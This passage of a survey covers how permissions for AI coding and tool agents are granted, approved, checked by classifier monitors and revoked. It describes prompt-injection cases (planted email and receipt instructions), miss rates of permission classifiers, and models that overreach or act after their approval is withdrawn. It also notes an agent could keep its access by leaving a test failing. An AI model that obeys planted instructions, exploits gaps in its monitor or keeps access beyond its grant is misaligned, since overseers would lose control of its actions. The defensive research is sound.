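The agent should ask for more permissions only if no adequate plan meets this condition. It should then ask only for the permissions its best plan lacks, A(π) ∖ G. If that plan needs something outside L, the engineer cannot grant it.

Suppose the maintenance agent needs to find out when a fault first appeared. It could request access to the production log, or it could run the tests on older versions of the code. Running the tests is slower but requires no access beyond what the ticket grants, so the agent should try that first unless it would use up the two hours.

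An agent can compare plans in this way only if it knows what authority each one requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes showing the planner how much authority each plan would require. It describes a coding assistant whose GitHub token gives access to all of its user's repositories and provides around 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools, but its interface doesn't mark the others as excessive.

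Under their proposal, which they call elastic least privilege, the agent normally holds a small baseline of authority. It can temporarily acquire more within an envelope that its owner has set, and pays out of a budget that refills over time. The price rises with the power of the permission. Reading might have a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. It also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside. If φ is the fraction of the combination that the agent would have, the multiplier is

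s = 1/(1 − φ).

Holding one of the three permissions gives a multiplier of 1.5, and holding two gives 3. Holding all three would make the multiplier infinite, so the software that issues credentials does not grant the third. The planner can see the penalty each option would add and the penalty it is incurring for unused permissions, and it can give permissions back early.

Parkinson and colleagues trace the idea of pricing access to a 2004 report for the US intelligence community, which proposed a token equal to the risk of letting an average employee with Secret clearance read one document on screen for a day. Designers of later schemes worried that budget decisions would burden the people making them. An agent's planner, by contrast, can check the price before every step. But those designers could expect people to save their budgets, because heavy spending made an audit more likely. A language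 model has no such reason to save unless its developers give it one, so the issuer has to enforce the budget.

No experiments have tested the proposal yet, and it is unclear whether planners would respond to the prices. The prices also depend on weights that somebody has to choose. For example, to rank the two BigQuery scopes by a single number, somebody must first decide how much reading is as bad as a little writing.

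### Looking around before asking

Often an agent cannot plan a task until it has gathered some information. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Until the agent opens the email, nobody can tell which tools the task needs.

The four systems handle this differently. MiniScope lets the agent submit a new plan after each round of results and asks the user about any additional scopes. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca has trouble with such tasks because the model that writes the policy never sees the email. PAuth treats a value that depends on reading a file as unpredictable and asks the user about the call that uses it. The agent can avoid the question by reading the file first and adding the missing address to the task before the user signs it, but then it needs authority to read the file before any signed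 task grants that authority.

Progent's first policy allows only a search for Alice's email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The model proposes adding the tools for this, which requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent automatically narrows the policy so that messages can go only to that account. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this leads the model to propose another expansion, the solver can't distinguish it from the legitimate one, because both came from an email, so it can only pass the decision to the approver.

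CapScope, described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), avoids this risk by setting a ceiling on the coding agent's authority for the whole task before the agent sees any project files or tool output. Instructions planted in those files or outputs therefore can't change the ceiling. However, the authority the task needs must be predicted without seeing the project, and results from AuthBench suggest that models make such predictions unreliably even when they have information about the environment.

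Zhou and Zhang argue that a first grant should leave room for useful discovery while limiting the actions that can follow. The maintenance company could do this by splitting its ticket into stages. In the first, the agent may read the code and the error log and run the tests on a machine without network access, but may not edit anything. The second adds permission to edit the files where the fault appears to be.

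Looking around carries its own risk, because the log may contain customer records or a planted instruction, and the agent still has what it read after its permission to read has ended. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat the agent as exposed until its context is discarded. Under their rule, an agent that has seen both sensitive data and untrusted text cannot get a channel to the outside for the rest of the session, even if the task requires it to send a report. A broad first look can therefore make the task impossible to finish. The company could avoid this by running the first stage in a separate session that passes on only a list of file names, which ordinary code checks against the files that exist. The second session would start without the customer records, but it would have to work out again what is wrong with the listed files.

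## Approvals that widen a grant during the task

However carefully the company stages its ticket, the maintenance agent will sometimes need something the ticket leaves out. Suppose it traces the fault to config.py, which the ticket doesn't name. The harness refuses the edit, so the agent asks for permission and gives its reason. The harness passes the request to the engineer, who may widen the ticket within the company's limits. If the engineer agrees, the grant changes from G to

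G′ = G ∪ {edit config.py},

and the agent's effective authority becomes L ∩ G′. The $50 and the two hours still apply, and config.py is the only new file.

In Zhang and Zhang's model, the engineer's approval counts as a new grant with a new ceiling. It has no effect outside L, so deleting a production table would still require an exception to the limit.

The approval has to cover exactly what the engineer read. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approval screen that takes the tool, file and recipient from a monitor's records instead of the agent's description. If any of these changes after the review, the system checks again. Zhou and Zhang add that a request should explain what further access it would permit and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

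### Evidence and authorisation

Many questions that arise during a task need no approval because the answer only settles a choice the grant already covers. In Zhou and Zhang's report example, the directory entry for Alice settles such a choice. Copying in Bob would enlarge the grant, so someone entitled to enlarge it has to decide. A correct address for Bob in the directory doesn't show that anyone decided to send him the report.

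A source needs authority to approve an action even when the form of its answer is restricted. Suppose a workflow asks a source whether a draft may leave the organisation and accepts only "yes" or "no". This keeps out long planted instructions, but one "yes" could still release confidential data. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the system to check that the source is entitled to make that decision.

A principal can reduce the number of approvals by authorising some choices in advance. The engineer could let the agent edit any file in the parser folder that the error report names, without further approval. However, the grant would be larger from the start, and anyone able to influence the error report could influence which files the agent may edit.

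### How people answer approval prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. The high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely than prompts, although people also reject plans for being badly designed.

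Many users avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. About half of active command-line users had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands. Many of these rules covered Python or Node, which run any code the agent passes to them, so those rules allowed nearly everything.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It missed six of the commands that testers refused, so combining the two would have raised the total to 943. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a pattern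 consistent with approval fatigue.

The testers were not working on their own code or real projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Each met only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people at different points in a session. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it gives no figure for harmless commands that either side refused in the study. The result is good evidence that people miss dangerous commands among routine prompts, but the 13.6% may not apply to engineers protecting their own systems.

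*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and prompts didn't make the effects clear in 31. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code the script contains.

Users who skip approval prompts may still supervise the agent. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced Claude Code users enabled automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

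### A second model as the approver

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a second model, called a classifier, which decides whether an action may go ahead. The agent can read files and edit those in its project folder without this check, with a few exceptions. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could mislead the classifier, and the tools' output because it may contain planted instructions. As a result, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

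For each action, the classifier checks a list of prohibited kinds of action and their exceptions, then checks whether the user authorised this particular action. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches", for instance, doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged ones. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

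Anthropic reported these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, a small enough sample that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

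In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. The request was evidence of what the user wanted, but the user had not decided to allow a force-push.

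Ambiguous requests make this much worse. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks such as cancelling a user's old computing jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised actions. Some were file edits the classifier never checked, but it allowed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did check. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together.

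Much of the problem is that requests often don't state the rules the agent must follow. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. However, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output, such as a rule that the agent may delete only the user's own files.

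Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the recorded actions again. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. In a separate comparison across nine models, telling the checkers more about the targets reduced misses only when the rules were explicit. For example, knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help unless the request excludes colleagues' files. The added rules were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key, but the rules in an engineer's ticket often won't be.

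Even with complete rules, Codex's checker made the further mistake of treating low risk as a substitute for permission. In one run, it rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them anyway, nearly always citing their small scale or reversibility.

The published results are better against planted instructions. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models using auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% even with permission checks switched off, so the test could show little about what auto mode adds. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study and asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts it could stop a malicious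 package whose instructions for running its tests include downloading a second program that steals data. He would rather keep dangerous tools and sensitive data out of the agent's reach.

### What an approval cannot unlock

Auto mode has soft and hard prohibitions. A user can lift a soft one by naming the action and whatever makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't identify the branch. According to Anthropic, the approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval.

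Nothing the user writes in the conversation can lift a hard prohibition. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, meaning sending code, secrets or other protected data to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own. These prohibitions apply only to the classifier, so a user can still approve the action outside auto mode or run the command personally.

A deny rule in an organisation's centrally managed settings is firmer, because it blocks matching commands in every mode. By contrast, Anthropic warns that a developer's personal exception can override an organisation's soft prohibition. The maintenance company should therefore make its rule against sending out customer data a hard prohibition. A deny rule can also help protect production data, but it does not replace withholding the database password.

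### How often to ask

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people answer them more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided whether to allow each action, another decided only on the ten that a model referred to them, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

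| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, referring some to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The group with its own rules did worst, although its difference from the group with the model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions, and then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. The session was too short to show the fatigue that builds up over 50 prompts.

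Better approval prompts seem to help more. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 960 approval decisions, half of them on requests that broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user has allowed the agent to send only totals to an approved auditor, but the agent asks to send a file containing the raw invoices. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% when the screen showed the user's restriction, the exact action and its consequence. They approved 32.5% when a chronological log showed the same facts, though the difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance.

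The fuller screen raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, and volunteers approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. At 100 prompts a day, the delay would add up to nearly half an hour. It is easier to justify for a few serious decisions than for every command.

Reusing an approval can remove many of the rest, but only if the approval has a written limit. If a user clicks "always allow" for a search tool while the agent looks for prices, the agent may later search the user's private files with the same permission. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, present ConLeash, which records where a call's input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data are and what effects the call has. If φ′ is a boundary the user has approved and φ is the boundary of a new call, ConLeash allows the call without a prompt only if

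φ ⊑ φ′,

meaning that φ lies within φ′ in all four respects. A user who approves searches in the sales folder won't see another prompt for that folder, but will if the agent tries to search the home directory. Users can also set prohibitions that no later approval overrides.

On 984 test sequences, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of calls that crossed a boundary. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 crossings. Li and colleagues built the main benchmark themselves and excluded malicious tool servers. The method depends on users choosing sensible boundaries. Only 16 people took part in the user study.

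The written limit should come from an explicit choice. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and concluded that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure. A system that turned ten hurried approvals into a standing permission would be granting authority that the user never decided to give.

For the maintenance company, reusing approvals within written limits is probably the best way to handle routine requests, such as rerunning the same tests. A classifier can check other actions if the ticket states its scope. The company can reserve detailed prompts for actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. If nobody entitled to approve such an action is available, the agent should wait, unless the company has arranged emergency access like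 that used in some hospitals. The approval for config.py should carry the ticket's number so the harness doesn't keep applying it after the task.

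## Expiry and revocation

The engineer's ticket expires when the tests pass or after two hours, whichever comes first. Most research on agents' permissions has focused on granting and checking them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and state between tasks, found almost no mechanisms for withdrawing a permission during use or letting it expire.

### What can end a grant

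A grant can end at a set time, after a number of uses, at the end of a phase, after an observed event, or when someone withdraws it. For the maintenance agent, each ending can come too early or too late:

| What ends the grant | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|
| A clock | Time runs out after the agent has changed parser.py but before it has made the matching change in config.py | The agent finishes in 20 minutes and keeps its access for another 100 |
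| A number of uses | A test that fails at random uses up the 30 permitted test runs | The agent needs ten runs, and the other 20 remain available |
| The end of a phase | The agent moves on to final testing, finds a mistake and can no longer edit | Nothing marks the editing phase as over |
| An observed event | The tests pass by luck before the fault is gone | The tests never pass |
| A decision | The engineer cancels the ticket while the test server is restarting | The engineer goes home and forgets the ticket |

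A longer expiry time reduces interruptions but lets the agent keep its access for longer after the work is done. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that when a token expires partway through a task, the agent may get a new one without anyone confirming again what the access is for. If the harness renews the token automatically, a two-hour limit has no effect.

Zhang and Zhang's formal model limits a grant by the number of protected actions instead of hours, although they note that a system can use both. With only a count, the agent loses no authority while it waits an hour for an answer. But the grant also never runs out while the agent is idle, so an attacker who takes over the agent a month later could use whatever remains.

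Ending a grant at an event matches the work more closely than a time limit does, but only if the agent can't control the event. The maintenance agent is allowed to edit test_parser.py, so it could keep its access by leaving one test failing. The company therefore needs a time limit as well. If the grant ends as soon as any condition is met, adding conditions can only shorten it. This limits leftover access but makes interruptions more likely.

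Authority can also lapse through disuse. Zhang and Zhang suggest dropping any permission the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps or since the last change of phase. Without such a rule, they expect active authority to rise to the ceiling and stay there. The rule reduces the authority the agent typically holds, but the agent can regain a lapsed permission with the same evidence as before.

Ending each permission right after the step that needs it would leave an agent with the least leftover authority. *CreepScope* (2026), which measures leftover authority, simulates this with an answer key that lists what each step requires. It therefore treats the result as a best case that no deployed system could match.

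### PORTICO, step by step

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a reference monitor for coding agents that closes temporary permissions when their purpose ends. For each task, PORTICO works from a written contract that lists the agent's initial scope, the resources it may request later, the events that close those temporary grants, and the prohibitions that always apply.

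In the main example, the agent has to carry a new timeout setting from one file, api.py, into another, serialization.py.

1. The agent starts with access to api.py, its test file and the command that runs the tests.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids it.
3. It requests access to serialization.py. The contract lists this file as available on request, so PORTICO issues temporary handles for reading and writing it. A handle is a reference that works only for one task, one grant, one resource and one kind of use.
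4. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
5. PORTICO runs the tests, and they pass. This closes the grant, and PORTICO removes the handles from the agent's tools before its next step.
6. The agent tries an old handle again, and PORTICO rejects it. The agent may still remember the file's name and contents, but it can't open the file without a new grant.

PORTICO checks the global prohibitions on every request, including requests for new access. They can cover reading credential files, for instance, or pushing code to a shared repository. Leaving aside a separate check on the task's phase, the agent's usable permissions at step t are

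Vₜ = (E₀ ∪ Tₜ) ∖ D,

where E₀ is the initial scope, Tₜ the temporary permissions still open and D the prohibitions. Closing a grant removes its permissions from Tₜ. The maintenance company's standing limits would belong in D, where no temporary grant could lift them.

PORTICO accepts closing events only from trusted sources, such as tests it ran itself, the software that manages the workflow, or an authenticated person. If the model writes that it has completed a subgoal, PORTICO records the claim but neither closes nor extends the grant. Reopening a closed grant also requires a new trusted event.

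To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that issued the same grants at the same times but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs and made the same decisions until PORTICO withdrew the grants. When the agent then tried to reuse its old access, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the other system allowed them all. In a separate check with old write permissions, PORTICO carried out none of six forbidden writes, while the other system carried out all six.

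A system that never revokes access will accept old handles, so these results mainly confirm that PORTICO's mechanism works. They don't show how often agents would misuse leftover access on their own.

Revocation also reduced task completion. In supplementary trials on real software projects, PORTICO completed the task in 31 of 42 cases, while a system that kept temporary access open for the whole task completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed grants too early or provided no trusted way to reopen them, and to models that didn't request a new grant.

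PORTICO also enforces any mistakes in the contract. When Santos-Grueiro removed serialization.py from the list of available files, PORTICO blocked the legitimate work. When the contract included the file in the initial scope, the agent had access from the start. When the contract wrongly offered the packaging notes, PORTICO let the agent read them. Eight templates covered all 70 test episodes, which suggests that a company needn't write every contract from scratch. However, Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts took to write.

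### Requests already under way

Revoking a credential prevents new requests that depend on it, but doesn't recall requests already sent. Suppose the maintenance agent orders a $30 analysis, the payment service queues the order, and the engineer then cancels the ticket. The payment may still go through, because the service may not check the agent's credential again. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can likewise continue after its parent has changed the plan, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown.

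New requests may not stop at once either. If services accept a credential until it expires, the number of requests that can still get through is roughly

v(T + δ),

where v is the number of requests per second, T the credential's lifetime and δ the time the withdrawal takes to reach the services. *VERA* (2026), a study of how to withdraw delegations between agents, proposes this as a budget for outdated authority. With two requests per second, a 60-second credential and a five-second delay, the agent could make 130 more requests. Shorter lifetimes reduce this number but require more frequent renewal.

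A stop command may not stop the task. *Airlock* (2026) compares the cancellation guarantees of several agent systems. Under A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, the receiver attempts to cancel a task but doesn't guarantee success. Under the Model Context Protocol, the receiver may ignore a cancellation request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports a test in which a user interrupted a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that the command had stopped before completion, but in all three trials the command ran to the end and made its change.

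In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks. Five can ask for approval before an action, but in all five, another action started in the same step could go ahead while the first waited for approval. If the maintenance agent asks to edit config.py and restart the server at the same time, the restart could happen before the engineer rejects both. Khan also found actions that took effect after a framework had reported a cancellation or timeout.

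In trials designed to expose the approval fault, live models triggered it in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear. Khan's remedy, a reference monitor outside the framework, blocked all the measured violations and added about a millisecond per change.

### Checking at the moment of effect

An approval that an agent read before preparing a change may no longer be valid when the agent submits the change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore proposes that the service making the change check authority in the same indivisible step as the change itself. Otherwise, someone could withdraw the approval between the check and the change.

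The rule against combining two grants to justify one action also applies to approvals. Suppose one manager approved an edit to version 7 of a file, and the file has since changed to version 8. Another manager approved an edit to version 8 but then withdrew that approval. A system that checked separately for an approval that has not been withdrawn and for an approval of the current version would find both, although nobody currently approves an edit to version 8.

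Published security advisories show that such gaps occur in practice. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 faults, all since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval stayed in force after a relevant change. For example, a user approved running a script, someone rewrote the script, and the product ran the new version. In the other 12, the approval never covered what the product did. Thirteen of the 17 faults concern OpenClaw, so the sample doesn't indicate how common the problem is across agent products.

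Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice a change in authority by themselves. The instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. During each task, the software withdrew the approval or altered a condition. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change when the service didn't check:

| Model | No signal | Notice sent | Status tool available |
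|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent could not have discovered the change, so the first column partly reflects missing information. The status tool could reveal the change only if the agent queried the tool afterward, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 34 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in only 12. Notices worked much better, although they can't help if the approval ends after the agent has sent its request.

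On coding tasks with a protected release service, three leading models made no unauthorised releases to production. In 11 of 12 cases where the approval had ended without notice, they released the code to a test environment they had separate permission to use. Checking approval at the moment an action takes effect therefore needn't end the task, provided the instructions offer an authorised alternative.

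The check is harder when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact action. The approval service issues the reservation, and the other service uses it up as it makes the change. A reservation can stay valid until it expires even if the original approval is withdrawn, so its lifetime should be short. But in one test with 16 workers sharing a process, almost no 100-millisecond reservations were still valid when their requests arrived. Completion rose above 95% when each worker had its own process on cloud machines and the workers changed different items. A company should measure how long its requests take before choosing a lifetime.

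### Confirming that delegated work has stopped

If the maintenance agent has passed work to sub-agents and outside services, the engineer needs to know whether any of it can still take effect. An acknowledged cancellation, a closed program or a revoked token doesn't establish this. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a protocol with six steps:

1. A central ledger retires the ticket's authority, so nobody can issue or delegate anything further under it.
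2. The system lists the work that depends on that authority. A job that also has valid authority from another ticket may continue, but only after the system switches it to that ticket without widening what it may do.
3. Each service that could make a lasting change sets up a fence, which rejects later requests under the retired ticket. The service also accounts for the relevant requests it accepted before the fence.
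4. The system matches each message sent between services with a record that the receiver accepted it, rejected it or let it expire. Otherwise, two services could both report empty queues while a job was travelling between them.
5. Each service signs a report of what it has stopped and what remains.
6. A verifier combines the reports and declares the ticket's work stopped, not stopped or undetermined.

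Missing evidence never counts as success, however long the engineer waits. If a service can't list its pending work or set up a fence, the verdict stays undetermined unless other evidence shows that work is still active. This could be common for companies that rely on outside services they can't modify.

In Zhu and Wang's tests, a worker process acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted an action it had already scheduled. The action went through in two runs that used cancellation alone and in one that retired the authority without a fence. In two runs that retired the authority and used a fence, the fence rejected the action. All 17 test scenarios produced the expected results, but they used simulated effects and no remote services.

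A verdict of "stopped" doesn't mean anything has been undone. If the engineer cancels between the edits to parser.py and config.py, the code remains broken, and the agent no longer has permission to restore it. The company could let the harness restore the last working version of the two files after the ticket ends. The harness would need a small, separate permission for this, which the agent shouldn't be able to use.

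### Changes to the agent that a grant can survive

So far, each ending has depended on the task or on someone's decision. The agent itself can also change while the ticket is open. Zhang and Zhang therefore attach a transition envelope to each grant, a list of the kinds of change the grant may survive. They distinguish six kinds, which can overlap:

| Kind of change | Example for the maintenance agent |
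|---|---|
| Control | The supplier switches to a new model, or the agent adopts a new skill |
| Tools | The harness adds a tool with network access |
| Delegation | The agent creates a sub-agent |
| Phase | The agent moves from testing code to publishing it |
| Trusted context | The agent saves text from a customer's bug report as a lasting rule |
| Enforcement | Someone weakens the sandbox or the approval rules |

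The grant remains valid only if every change since the engineer issued it is of a kind included in the envelope. Otherwise, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, and the engineer must decide what happens.

This check is still needed even though the agent's authority has a fixed ceiling. Suppose the supplier switches to a new model halfway through the repair. The agent has the same tools, and the ceiling still limits its effects, but the engineer chose the ticket's limits with the old model in mind. If the envelope doesn't include a change of model, the monitor suspends the ticket.

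Simpler rules handle such changes less well. Cancelling the grant whenever anything about the agent changed would stop the repair each time the agent saved a note. Checking only the list of tools would miss the new model and the move to publishing. Asking the engineer before every protected action would catch more but bring back the approval fatigue described earlier.

The maintenance ticket's envelope of acceptable changes could include ordinary notes and the move from inspection to editing, but exclude new models, new network tools and publishing. The envelope should stay fixed once the engineer issues the ticket. If it could shrink during the task, a change that was acceptable when it was made could later invalidate the grant.

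A monitor can apply the envelope only to changes it observes, and a supplier might replace a model without announcing it. Zhang and Zhang also haven't measured how often their rule would suspend useful work over harmless changes, so only their reasoning supports it.

### No standing permissions, or a few

The strictest policy on expiry is to give agents no permissions between tasks, which security engineers call zero standing privileges. Under this policy, even the maintenance agent's read access would start when a ticket arrived and end when the ticket closed.

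The main argument for this policy is that attackers and malfunctioning agents can use permissions that nobody currently needs. Noyan notes that OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, lists lasting excess privilege as a central failure of deployed agents. Microsoft describes how the excess can build up when a team gives an agent read access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than the repairs require. Microsoft also warns that temporary access with no expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

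However, people or software must issue each temporary grant. If people do it, the extra prompts add to approval fatigue, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that this leads to broad "remember my approval" grants, which are standing permissions. If software issues a grant whenever the agent requests one, short-lived credentials would still limit the damage from a stolen token, but they wouldn't stop a compromised agent, which could keep requesting new ones. The agent's work would also depend on the issuing service being available.

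Microsoft recommends that an agent keep a stable identity and minimal standing permissions, receive more permissions when a particular workflow needs them, and automatically return to the minimum afterwards. The stable identity helps investigators trace what the agent did and gives the company one account to disable in an emergency.

A standing permission doesn't require a standing credential. In Santos-Grueiro's design, an "Allow Always" rule can remain in force while the approval service issues a fresh authorisation for each exact action the rule covers. The user isn't prompted again, but withdrawing the rule blocks further authorisations.

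Standing permissions are reasonable for routine work that is easy to reverse, and temporary grants are better for everything else. A company's maintenance agent, for example, could keep permission to read ordinary source code and run tests in a disposable sandbox without network access. Editing code and restarting the test server would require an open ticket. Reading customer records should also require one, even though it changes nothing, because nobody can reverse a disclosure. The company should review the standing permissions on a fixed date, since someone may later add customer records to test data that was harmless when the agent first received access.

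## Build-up of authority and loss of limits in long tasks

The maintenance agent can end a long repair with more authority and fewer limits than it had at the start. It gains permissions as it works and may keep them after it no longer needs them. The harness also shortens the conversation to make room for new material, which can remove a rule the engineer stated an hour earlier.

### Measuring privilege creep

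Privilege creep is authority that stays usable after the last step that justified it. *CreepScope*, from October 2026, measures it by comparing what an agent could do at each step with what the step requires. Let Aₜ be the set of permissions the agent can use at step t, and Nₜ the set it needs for that step. Over a task of T steps, the total excess exposure is

|A₁ ∖ N₁| + |A₂ ∖ N₂| + … + |A_T ∖ N_T|,

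which counts one unit for every unneeded permission at every step. An unneeded permission can be early (a later step needs it), stale (an earlier step needed it and no later one does) or irrelevant to the whole task. The stale units measure privilege creep. A separate figure, the residue, counts the permissions that remain usable after the task ends.

Suppose the maintenance agent has to read the error log, edit config.py and then message the server's owner, and each step needs one permission. The table shows the excess under three ways of granting them:

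| Step | All granted at the start | Granted on demand and kept | Each ends with its step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit config.py | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Message the owner | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Granting permissions on demand halves the total but leaves as much stale authority as granting everything at the start. Under both schemes, the agent can still read the log while it edits config.py, and can still read the log and edit config.py while it writes to the owner, which makes 1 + 2 = 3 stale units. The other three units in the first column are early permissions. Both schemes also leave a residue of three permissions.

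*CreepScope* repeats the calculation for 12 simulated workflows in file storage, communication and cloud operations. It adds a fourth scheme, in which the agent holds every permission available in its field. These are the averages per workflow:

| Scheme | Early | Stale | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every permission in the field | 13 | 13 | 91.33 | 117.33 |
| All the task needs, from the start | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
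| Granted on demand and kept | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Each ends with its step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that narrows its grants from the first scheme to the second removes 78% of the excess but none of the privilege creep. To reduce the creep, it has to end stale permissions during the task.

These numbers follow from the way the workflows were designed. Each has four to seven steps, every step needs exactly one permission, and no permission is needed twice. An agent that keeps everything through T such steps accumulates

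0 + 1 + … + (T − 1) = T(T − 1)/2

stale units, so the build-up grows with the square of the task's length. A 40-step task of this kind would reach 780. Real tasks return to the same files and tools, so they would accumulate less, but they would also suffer more if permissions ended after every step. The zero in the last row is the best case mentioned earlier, which relies on an answer key.

*CreepScope* also includes a live test of a small model, Qwen2 7B, on one simulated email task. The agent had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After it sent the reply, it received a delivery receipt containing a planted instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to do so in all 12 runs with this instruction. It succeeded in the nine where it still had permission to send and failed in the three where that permission had expired. It completed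 the required steps in every run. The model made the same choices in all three repetitions under each permission scheme, so the test is effectively one example of expiry containing a mistake and doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes.

### Approvals that outlast the task

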